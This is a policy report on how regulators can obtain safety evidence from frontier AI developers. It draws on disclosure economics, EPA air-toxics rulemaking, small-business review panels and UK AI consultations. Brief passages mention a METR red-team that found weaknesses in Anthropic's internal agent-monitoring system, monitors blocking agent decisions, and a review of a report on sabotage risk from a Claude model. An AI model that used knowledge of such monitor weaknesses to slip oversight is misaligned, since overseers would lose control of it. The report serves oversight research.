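# How Regulators Should Collect Safety Evidence from Frontier AI Developers

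## What safety evidence is and why regulators must ask developers for it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety evidence is anything that helps show whether one of these models or its developer's practices are safe. It can be documents, test results, incident reports, testimony, or access to the model itself.

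Nearly all safety evidence starts out inside the companies. An official can buy access to a released model and test it, but cannot learn from that access alone how the company trained the model, what went wrong along the way, or which stronger models the company already uses internally.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for closing this gap in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that dangerous capabilities can appear in a new model without warning and are hard to detect, so regulators need information about development as well as finished products. They proposed disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the case for reporting did not come only from the industry's critics.

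### What the developer knows

Unreleased models are the clearest example. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A regulator who tested only the models Anthropic sold would not have examined any of these models.

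Developers also know how much computation went into training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its initial reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than that. Officials relying on the old threshold would have received no report on most of those models, and they had no sure way of knowing this until Kaplan disclosed it.

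Developers also hold evidence about their daily operations. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures that no outsider could have produced, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) summarised. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. More than 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its internal platform, and automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. In one week in July, 6% of the computation Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. These figures are useful, but Anthropic chose both the measures and the week.

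### Kinds of evidence

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists in detail what developers could report, sorted into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Noam Kolt, the lead author, did the work at Google DeepMind. The table's examples of documents, test results and incidents come from that list. Its examples of testimony and access come from METR, including the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the assessors access to their most capable internal models.

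| Kind | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | An account of the company's security standards, including cases where staff did not follow them | The company writes them knowing who will read them |
| Test results | What a team of biologists got a model to do when they tried to misuse it, with the team's size and skills | They depend on how hard the testers tried |
| Incident reports | A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a near miss | They cover only what the company noticed |
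| Testimony | Interviews with researchers about how much AI speeds up their work | People judge their own work badly |
| Access | Sessions with an unreleased model, including the text of its step-by-step reasoning | It takes time and rare skills to use |

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A developer that stopped the test sooner could have truthfully reported that its model failed. A test result is therefore of little use to a regulator without the token budget and method behind it.

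Testimony can also be weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the research-and-development section of an Anthropic risk report, which relied on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's sample size, the coarseness of its questions and the way they were framed, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Two purposes and three routes

A government that is still writing its rules needs to know how the industry works, including what tests exist, what they cost and which safeguards hold up. Averages and anonymous answers are often enough for this. Without such knowledge, officials can overlook what matters most. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad models on which other products build, at all. To check whether a particular firm follows the rules, a regulator needs evidence that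 is attributed, dated and, above all, complete. A single missing test result may decide whether a particular model is fit for release, even though it would hardly matter to a rule for the whole industry.

There are three ways to get either sort: invite, compel or inspect.

Governments invite evidence through a consultation, which publicly asks for comments on their proposals, or through a call for evidence, which asks for facts and experience before they have settled on a proposal. Anyone may respond, but responding is voluntary and respondents choose what to send. Developers' voluntary promises to share more vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and their commitments to share test results ranged from 0% to 77% of what the reviewers looked for. All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators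 report without suppression.

A regulator needs a law behind it to compel evidence. It can then send a named company an information request, which is a written demand with legal force, or impose a standing duty to report. But it can obtain only evidence that exists, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A firm that is allowed to hide bad results has something to gain from running a test and little to lose. Once it must hand over whatever it finds, the test can hurt it as easily as help it, and a bad result may later be used in court. So a duty to disclose results probably has to come with a duty to run the tests.

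In an inspection, outsiders examine a company directly, as inspectors already do in nuclear power, banking and meat production. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model through an external interface reveals little about whether the company's own controls work, and that assessors need access to its live systems, staff and files to find out. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The drawback is that on-site assessors will come across secrets unrelated to the assessment, sometimes by accident.

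### When silence is bad news

One argument from economics implies that regulators should hardly need to ask developers for safety evidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller may say as little as he likes about the number inside but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller anticipates this and states the true number.

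This result is called unravelling, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it using student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. Employers will assume the others have the average remaining grade, 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. The average of those still silent then drops to 2.45, the next group reveals its grades, and so on down to the lowest grade.

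Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version and named a regulated firm and its regulator as one case it might fit. In the proof, a seller can always reveal everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full truth would. The buyer understands the seller's strategy, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. Since those estimates are never too low, they cannot be too high either, which means nothing relevant stays hidden.

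If that held for AI, a regulator could assume that anything missing from a developer's account was unfavorable. Milgrom says openly that his result depends on the buyer being able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so being able to tell when the seller is holding something back.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when its release would do their business no harm. In the best-known version of his answer, some managers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Go back to the students, and let a share *p* of them have no transcript. Write *μ* for the average grade, *T* for the grade below which students with transcripts keep quiet, and *F(T)* for the share of all students below *T*. Employers then value a silent student at

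*V* = [*pμ* + (1 − *p*) *F(T)* × (average grade below *T*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) *F(T)*]

and the cut-off settles where *T* = *V*, because a student exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way. If one student in ten has no transcript, *T* comes out at about 2.48, and almost a quarter of the students who do have transcripts hide them. If half have none, the cut-off rises to about 2.83. A few honest blanks are enough to give cover to a good many dishonest ones.

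Smith suggests clinical trials as a fitting example, since investors often cannot tell whether a company has a result yet. Outsiders have much the same problem with safety tests on AI models, because only the developer knows how many it ran and when.

### One pass out of five

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. A dangerous model passes any given safety test half the time and a safe one passes 95% of the time, and the tests are independent of one another. The regulator picks one test in advance and the model passes. By Bayes' rule the chance that it is dangerous is now

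(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86, or about 12%.

If the firm runs five tests and submits one pass of its own choosing, that pass barely helps the regulator tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A dangerous model will pass at least one of the five tests about 97% of the time, and a safe model almost always will.

| What the regulator learns | Chance that the model is dangerous |
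|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One test, fixed in advance, passed | about 12% |
| One pass, picked by the firm from five tests | about 19.5% |
| All five results: five passes | about 1% |
| All five results: four passes | about 16% |
| All five results: three passes | about 78% |

Selective disclosure means reporting true, favourable results and leaving out the rest. For example, a firm with three passes and two failures has a model that is probably dangerous, but it can still submit just one of the passes. Milgrom studied a similar case, in which a buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. If the firm shows a pass, that assumption rules nothing out, because a pass is already the best possible result.

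The meaning of a single reported pass depends heavily on what the regulator knows about the other four tests. If it knows that the firm ran five tests and was free to send all the results, one pass suggests that the other four failed, and the chance of danger rises above 99%. The same report can therefore imply a 12%, 19.5% or near-certain chance of danger, which is a good reason to make developers register their tests before running them, or list every test they ran, with a penalty for omissions.

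The 1% figure is optimistic. If all five tests share a blind spot, so that a model that passes one passes them all, five passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of danger stays at 12%. Weak tests also provide little evidence of safety. If a dangerous model passes a test 90% of the time, a pass on a single test chosen in advance lowers the risk only to about 19%.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reason to disclose selectively in model cards, the summaries they publish with a model. It suggests that tying the cards to usage policies and licences would make selective disclosure harder to sustain. That seems optimistic when one company writes all three. The paper also suggests outside audits, which address the problem more directly.

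Another remedy is to listen to people who want the opposite outcome from the developer. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that a well-informed and sceptical decision-maker may not need competition between informants to learn the truth. A poorly informed one does, but competition is generally not enough unless the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica put it, some informant must want the truth known, whatever it is. In these models, that informant can also prove it. In practice, a campaign group may want a failed test made public but have no copy of it, and rival developers can test a released model but not an internal one. Employees and outside assessors are often the only opposing informants with any proof, so any scheme for collecting evidence should include protection for whistleblowers.

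### Trade secrets and publication

Disclosure also has a downside for the discloser, which is enough to stop the unravelling. In a model by Verrecchia that Smith works through, a student who reveals a grade loses a fixed amount. If that loss is worth 0.3 of a grade point, everyone below 2.6 keeps quiet, and the employer can no longer assume that a silent student has the lowest possible grade. For a frontier developer, the main loss is that competitors would learn from what it discloses.

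METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how large the conflict can get. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, including that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risk METR was worried about. The second argument deserves some weight, but a developer could use it to withhold almost anything about how it builds its models.

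The public version of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August left out uncertainty that the private version included. METR, which had read both, said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher.

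Developers sometimes share information even when it could help their competitors. When OpenAI published internal measurements of its models' training, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were worth it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

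Kolt and colleagues would ease the conflict by sending different evidence to different readers. Only governments would see how a company builds its models. Evidence on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers report too. They admit that these two kinds of evidence overlap, since a technique that makes a model behave well can also make it more capable. Some evidence, such as a usable account of how a model helped with a pathogen, should not be published, whoever owns it.

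Even when information stays secret, readers can at least know that it exists. METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. It judged the redactions on their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to the conclusion. The last criterion may be the most useful to an outsider. In its February to March exercise, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. It said that it could not make the same statement in November.

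### Who can afford to answer, and who gets a meeting

Unequal resources distort evidence in two ways. First, Kolt and colleagues note that developers may lack the means to collect, document and report what a regulator wants. A large company can put lawyers and policy staff on a consultation, while a company with ten engineers may let the deadline pass. Officials then hear a great deal about the practices of large firms and are likely to write rules that suit them. Second, Dye's model suggests that a large company with something to hide can also stay silent, as long as officials can't tell whether a company is withholding evidence or lacks the resources to respond. Helping small firms respond, or clearly exempting them, makes it easier for officials to interpret a large firm's silence.

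The second distortion is lobbying access, meaning private meetings and other contact with officials that other interested parties do not get. The worry is not unique to AI, since researchers have measured business influence on US air-pollution rules. No opponent is present to contradict a claim made in a private meeting, so the competition that Milgrom and Roberts had in mind never takes place. A published record of the meeting and of the papers handed over would let opponents respond afterwards.

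According to KSL, METR takes no payment from developers, but it relies on them for access and for free use of their models. That dependence gives an assessor some reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are critical enough to suggest that it has resisted this pressure, but a regulator with a legal right of access would not need the developer's permission.

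## Who was heard in US air-pollution rules, and how small firms got a panel

Private contact between companies and officials usually leaves too few records for anyone to measure its effect. But before proposing 90 rules on toxic air pollution, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) logged about 16,000 contacts with outsiders, although the law did not require them to log any. Much like an AI regulator, EPA had to write technical rules for companies that knew their own operations far better than it did.

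### How an agency makes a rule

US agencies write most of their binding rules through a procedure called notice and comment. Officials develop a proposal by reading the technical literature, commissioning studies and asking companies for data, which took almost four years on average for the air rules. Once they publish the proposal, anyone may comment on it, usually for 60 to 90 days. Officials then revise the text, answer the significant comments and publish the final rule, which took EPA about another year and a half.

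Companies and campaign groups can challenge the final rule in court, but they generally lose that right if they sent no detailed comments. Judges consider each objection separately and ask whether the agency answered it reasonably. A specific technical complaint therefore creates a legal risk for officials, whereas they can answer a general plea for cleaner air in a sentence.

These safeguards do not cover the years before the proposal, when officials may talk to some parties far more than others and need not publish a record of those talks.

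### Ninety rules on toxic air

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied nearly all the rules EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic emissions from large plants. Each rule covers one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Congress had told EPA to set limits for existing plants at least as strict as the average of the cleanest 12% in their industry.

Law students recorded from EPA's log for each rule who had contacted the agency, when and how. They then read EPA's account of the significant comments and marked each resulting change as weakening or strengthening the rule. The researchers chose EPA partly for its reputation for resisting capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they regulate. If industry dominated even at EPA, the cause was more likely to be the rulemaking procedure than compliant staff.

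| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |
| Final rules they challenged, alone or alongside the other side | 16 | 11 |

On these averages, before a proposal, industry had about 120 informal contacts with EPA for every one that a public-interest group had. Companies and EPA exchanged another 86 letters per rule over EPA's formal requests for data. State regulators, who often but not always wanted stricter limits, averaged nine contacts. Industry's lead narrowed at each later stage, but by then officials had probably settled the main choices. One company official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to EPA before the agency had really started.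 The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact".

Comments on a typical proposal raised 22 significant issues, and EPA changed the rule on about 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments (correlation 0.56). EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

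These averages imply roughly 16 requests to weaken each rule and five to strengthen it. If EPA had granted both kinds at the same rate, about three-quarters of the changes would still have weakened the rules. So most of the tilt toward weaker rules came from who was asking, and much less from how officials treated the requests.

Public-interest groups seem to have focused on suing EPA over missed deadlines. EPA issued 73% of the rules under court orders that followed such lawsuits, which Wagner and colleagues believe environmental groups brought. These suits are cheap and almost always succeed, but they may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends even more on companies for its data. The press gave the rules little attention too, with major newspapers covering only 12 of the 90.

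The counts of contacts are more reliable than the findings about influence. EPA's accounts rarely named the commenter, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. They also could not separate large changes from small ones. Their coders often disagreed, especially over changes that favoured public-interest groups, where the reliability score was 0.36, below the usual standard of 0.75.

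Wagner and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that the imbalance made the final rules meaningfully worse. EPA might, for instance, have expected the pressure and proposed stricter limits than it wanted. They doubt this, since officials could not predict how many objections would arrive and judges would not credit them for compromising with industry. They also note that environmental groups won five of the six cases that courts decided. That suggests some rules were too weak, but people tend to sue over the worst ones. Wagner's follow-up on the same 90 rules, *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them.

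### Studies of other agencies

The pattern extends beyond air pollution. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with the business share of the comments. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, that share was 57% overall, and the 40 rules came from agencies that regulate labour and transport. Wagner and colleagues list EPA among those agencies, apparently by mistake. If so, the two studies cover different agencies and support each other better than Wagner and colleagues realised.

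Lobbying continues after an agency has drafted its rule. The White House budget office reviews important drafts, and outsiders can request meetings with it. According to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of this review, Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when there was more lobbying at this stage, and that the process tended to favour business.

Other researchers are less pessimistic. In Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of very different organizations. A small AI company and a consumer group may have more influence if they make the same point together than either would alone. In Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, coalitions also did better when they mobilized more members of Congress, but those members sided disproportionately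 with business-led coalitions. Mass letter-writing is no substitute on obscure technical rules, because Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* shows that campaigns concentrate on a small portion of policies.

### Do companies simply know more?

Companies may dominate because they have the information EPA needs. EPA cannot identify the cleanest coke ovens, for example, without data from the companies that run them. About half of industry's contacts before the proposals concerned EPA's formal requests for information, and EPA also started more than a third of the informal correspondence. Wagner and colleagues quote an official from earlier research who said the agency brought companies in early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

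This explains much of the contact, but it explains the results less well. Some facts about a plant support a looser limit and others a stricter one, so if companies had supplied both kinds, more of the changes should have tightened the rules. A company has good reason to report that a filter is expensive, but little reason to volunteer that a cheaper one works. Industry also commented more on rules that cost the economy over $100 million a year, so the money at stake seems to have mattered as well as knowledge, although expensive rules may also be more complicated.

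The one-sided changes could also have an innocent explanation. An agency that knows little about costs may propose a limit that is too strict, and accurate information would then mostly loosen it. Wagner and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no independent measure of the right limit for each industry. The court cases are some evidence against it. EPA repeatedly declined to limit a pollutant because most plants had not yet found a way to control it, and judges held that the law required more.

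Knowledge and access probably both contributed. Either way, a regulator is better off choosing the questions than relying on what companies decide to bring. It also needs sources independent of the companies. EPA commissioned more than 20 contractor studies per rule on average, and some states sent it permits they had already issued, which described what plants could achieve in practice.

### Hiding evidence by sending too much

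A company can submit all its evidence and still make the unwelcome parts hard to find. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that US law encourages people to submit too much information. Nothing limits the amount, and a company's lawyers have good reason to include everything because the company may be unable to raise a point in court if it left that point out of its comments.

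Officials must then work through all this material. For the air rules, contractors sorted the comments by issue in reports that often exceeded 100 pages. Campaign groups with only a few staff cannot keep up and may drop out. Wagner wrote in a shorter 2011 version of the argument that decisions can then remain "for all practical purposes, in the dark" even though the documents are public. Rules that drew more industry comments tended to include more concessions, which fits this account, but a badly drafted rule would also attract more comments and need more changes.

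Suppose an AI developer mentions a failed safety test once in 4,000 pages, and an official has time to read only 400 of them, picked at random. The official has a 90% chance of missing it. A penalty for omissions would not help, because the developer has withheld nothing, and for the same reason the official has no missing information from which to infer a problem. Requesting "all relevant documents" would make the problem worse. The official would do better to ask for a short list of every test and its result, with the full documents available on request.

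### The panels Congress created in 1996

Few small firms can spare anyone to follow a rule for four years. The Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act of 1996 gave them a separate way to be heard. Before EPA proposes a rule, it must convene a Small Business Advocacy Review panel, unless it certifies that the rule would not seriously affect the finances of many small businesses, small local governments or small non-profits. The same requirement applies to the federal workplace safety agency and, since 2010, the federal consumer finance agency. The size limit for a small business varies by industry. At the time of the panel described below, it was 1,000 employees for a maker of surgical instruments and 200 for a wholesaler of medical equipment.

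The panel's members are federal officials from EPA, the White House budget office and the Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms' interests within the government, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions for Small Entities*. Small firms are not members but send advisers, whom EPA appoints after consulting the Office of Advocacy. EPA prefers owners and managers, but it may accept someone from a trade association that mainly represents small firms.

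Before the panel begins, EPA typically sends the advisers background information and asks for their first reactions. The panel then sends more material, holds a meeting or conference call, and invites written comments. It has 60 days to report on how the rule could affect small firms and how EPA might reduce the burden. EPA must consider the report and place it in the rule's public record, with the written comments attached. With the final rule, EPA must also explain what it changed in response to comments about small firms and publish a compliance guide in plain language.

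Only 6% of the 90 air-toxics rules triggered the small-business protections. EPA's list of *Small Business Advocacy Review (SBAR) Panels*, last updated in March 2026, has about 70 entries since 1997, and the latest panel finished in January 2024. *EPA Seeks Stakeholders to Participate as Small Entity Representatives* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) reported that EPA was looking for advisers for panels on asbestos and formaldehyde, but seven months later neither panel had begun.

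### One panel in practice

Ethylene oxide is a gas that companies use to sterilize medical devices and fumigate spices. EPA left its limits on emissions of the gas unchanged in 2006. The Environmental Protection Network recounts in *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) that a later review found the gas far more potent than EPA had assumed. EPA then began to plan stricter limits. Small firms owned about 27 of the industry's 103 plants, according to EPA's *Final Report of the Small Business Advocacy Review Panel* (2021).

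EPA accepted volunteers through a website for two weeks in December 2019, approached other firms directly and ended up with six advisers. It emailed them slides, fact sheets, questions and draft cost estimates two weeks before a first meeting in June 2020. All six attended, but only Midwest Sterilization Corporation of Missouri sent written comments. The panel itself began in November. Three advisers joined its December meeting, and again only Midwest sent written comments. The panel reported in April 2021.

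Midwest said it could not answer several of EPA's questions. EPA had asked whether new controls were affordable without saying how much gas they would have to remove. Midwest explained that going from 99% to 99.9% removal may mean replacing the equipment, even though the increase can sound minor. No adviser offered figures on profits or sales, even though EPA allowed firms to mark them as confidential.

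Some of Midwest's answers were useful. It warned that small firms would wait longer for new equipment because larger companies would pay extra for faster delivery, and that a plant must shut down while engineers connect the equipment. In response, the panel recommended that EPA publicise the possible extra year to comply. It also advised EPA to ask the Food and Drug Administration what would happen to medical supplies if many plants closed at once. The results were modest for a five-month exercise, since seven of the panel's 19 recommendations were for EPA to seek comment.

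Figures in the panel report also show the danger of exempting small firms. EPA's preliminary estimates put the added lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed neighbours above 100 in a million at 51 plants. Small firms owned 12 of these, including the only plant where the risk exceeded 10,000 in a million. Exempting small firms would have left out the plant with the highest estimated risk in the industry. An AI law that exempts companies by size could also miss serious risks, because a company with few employees can still have a dangerous model.

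EPA published its proposal in April 2023 and the final rule a year later. In between, the SBA Office of Advocacy (2023) warned that many small sterilizers would leave the market and that patients might go without sterile devices. Sterigenics (2023), a large sterilization company, quoted the office's concern for small firms in its letter opposing the proposal. In March 2026 EPA proposed to revise the rule, and the Office of Advocacy referred to its earlier warning in *EPA Proposes Revisions to EtO Standards for Commercial Sterilization Facilities* (2026).

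### Who speaks for small firms

The main complaint about the panels is that large companies use small firms for their own ends. In *Gaming the Rules*, written for the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, Weatherford and White (2014) examined 20 panels from 1998 to 2012. They found that trade associations were involved at every stage, nominating advisers, attending meetings and helping to write comments. Some nominees were association lawyers or consultants who did not run a small firm. When the workplace safety agency tried to exclude two nominees of the Chrome Coalition, an industry group, the coalition threatened to sue.

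Weatherford and White also criticised the Office of Advocacy for helping advisers develop comments that it would later assess as a panel member. EPA withheld the advisers' names until it published the proposed rule, so outsiders could not question their credentials in time. Public-health and environmental groups had no comparable opportunity to reply.

The SBA Office of Advocacy presents the panels as a chance for small firms to suggest less burdensome alternatives before an agency publishes its proposal. Involving trade associations also has a practical benefit, because they can read the documents for firms that have no time. Half the advisers on ethylene oxide missed the second meeting. But an association may also have large members who want something different from the small ones. Weatherford and White propose two low-cost requirements. The association's representative would promise in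 writing to speak only for the small members, and agencies would publish all advisers' names at least a month before a panel starts.

Others complain that EPA holds too few panels. Bloomberg Law reported on five rules that EPA had proposed without one. A former EPA lawyer told Bloomberg Law that avoiding panel review could help the agency get its work "out the door". EPA replied that there had been enough time for panels if any had been necessary.

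There is little evidence about what the panels achieve. Weatherford and White judged that the panels delayed all 17 rules that agencies later finalised and weakened at least eight of them. The delay is fairly easy to document, since EPA typically takes four to ten months over a panel. The weakening is the two critics' own assessment, and they did not compare these rules with similar ones that had no panel. Most changes to the air-toxics rules also weakened them, and nearly all of those rules had no panel, so it is hard to tell how much difference the panels made.

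## The UK's open consultations on AI, 2023–2026

When the UK government began planning AI rules in 2023, it had no frontier AI law that let it require answers, so it mostly invited people to submit written responses. EPA, by contrast, could send companies formal requests for data while it was drafting its air rules.

The first consultation opened on 29 March 2023, when ministers published a white paper (a statement of the policy they intend to pursue). They proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, should apply five broad principles to AI in their own fields. Anyone could comment until 21 June.

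### Who answered in 2023

Officials asked 33 questions, 12 multiple-choice and 21 open. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) described the results in its official response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It received 409 written submissions, of which 359 remained after it removed blanks, spam and duplicates. Most came from a category that combined companies, trade associations and trade unions, so the figures do not separate employers' submissions from unions'.

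The list of respondents includes the British Pest Control Association and easyJet as well as Microsoft, Hugging Face and Stability AI. It is incomplete because officials named only those who used the online form and accepted its privacy terms. Another 150 submissions, 42% of the total, came by email, and the department did not name the senders. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, wrote in the foreword that all three supported the UK's approach, but readers cannot tell whether they sent submissions or what else they asked for.

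Officials also held 19 roundtables with 278 people. Seven were for industry, six for regulators, three for researchers, and three for small businesses, civil society and other groups. Officials intended some of the roundtables to reach those who seldom respond to consultations, such as small firms and open-source developers. The mix of participants was much better balanced than in EPA's contacts before its air rules. But the department also held 28 bilateral meetings and did not name the other participants in its response.

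### How officials summarised the answers

Department staff read and coded each submission, then described the results mostly in words. "Some" meant between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, "a majority" meant over half, and "a small number" meant fewer than ten people. "Many" meant a lot of people, but not more than half. Defining these words was good practice, but readers cannot work out the actual numbers for the questions on foundation models because the department did not say how many people answered them.

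Several creative-industry groups sent identical or very similar submissions about copyright, and the department counted every one. It left 84 emails out of the counts because they did not follow its questions, but used them in the written summaries. Both decisions are defensible, but a developer that sent its own detailed paper would not have affected the percentages. The department warned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

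### Opinions about frontier models

The consultation produced opinions about how to govern frontier models but no safety evidence about them. Only three of the 33 questions dealt specifically with foundation models. Officials asked what problems these models would cause for deciding legal responsibility, whether the amount of computation used to train them could help in governing them, and what might work better. They did not ask for test results, incident reports or access to a model, and their summary of the answers mentions none.

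The closest thing to evidence came from a question about how businesses managed AI risk. Almost half the organisations that answered said they used some process to assess risk, but their answers did not show whether those processes worked.

Some of the opinions were still useful. Half the respondents thought computation was an inadequate basis for rules, and many of them warned that technical progress would soon make any threshold obsolete. The department then suggested combining computation with tests of what a model can do. The sceptics seem to have been right, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the old US threshold.

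It is harder to tell how much the answers influenced the department's views on binding duties. The department wrote that it was exploring measures aimed at foundation models in response to "repeated calls" for such measures. According to its annex, only "a small number" of respondents, defined as fewer than ten, wanted statutory requirements on foundation models, while "some" wanted mandatory audits or evaluations. The repeated calls may have come from a few respondents or from several dozen. The department also relied on its own analysis, which found that existing laws were unlikely to control the risks from companies building the most capable models.

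In its response, the department made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop such models, which might cover transparency, risk management and corporate governance. But it would legislate only if, among other conditions, ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. This was circular, because ministers wanted evidence that voluntary measures were failing before they would compel developers to do anything, and developers held much of that evidence and could decline to provide it.

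In 2023, Donelan wrote directly to seven frontier developers asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did so before the AI Safety Summit that November. Anyone could see which companies had been asked and which had answered, so a refusal would have been embarrassing. The public learned more about how frontier developers handled safety from these policies than from the consultation, though a policy shows only what a company intends to do.

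### No bill by late 2026

A Labour government took office in July 2024 and promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. In March 2026, an opinion writer complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that the government had produced neither a bill nor a consultation on one in 20 months.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a House of Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the government had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

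The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. It found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models, and the committee warned that this cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. The committee wants a new regulator with power to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

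The committee's inquiry also came closer to collecting safety evidence than the 2023 consultation had. MPs questioned developers and former employees, and the committee lists its witnesses and the written evidence it published. According to the Society for Computers & Law, MPs learned that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contract terms that can discourage staff from raising concerns. Although testimony has weaknesses as evidence, this testimony concerned what happens inside the companies.

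At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had spoken to the AI Security Institute and had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. He asked AI companies to be transparent and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. But the government had not committed to new AI laws, Khan (2026) reported the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*. More than three years after the consultation closed, the prime minister still depended on frontier developers' willingness to tell him what they were finding.

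### Three later exercises

While the plans for frontier developers stalled, the government kept inviting comments on other parts of AI policy. It did not ask for safety evidence about frontier models in any of the three later consultations below.

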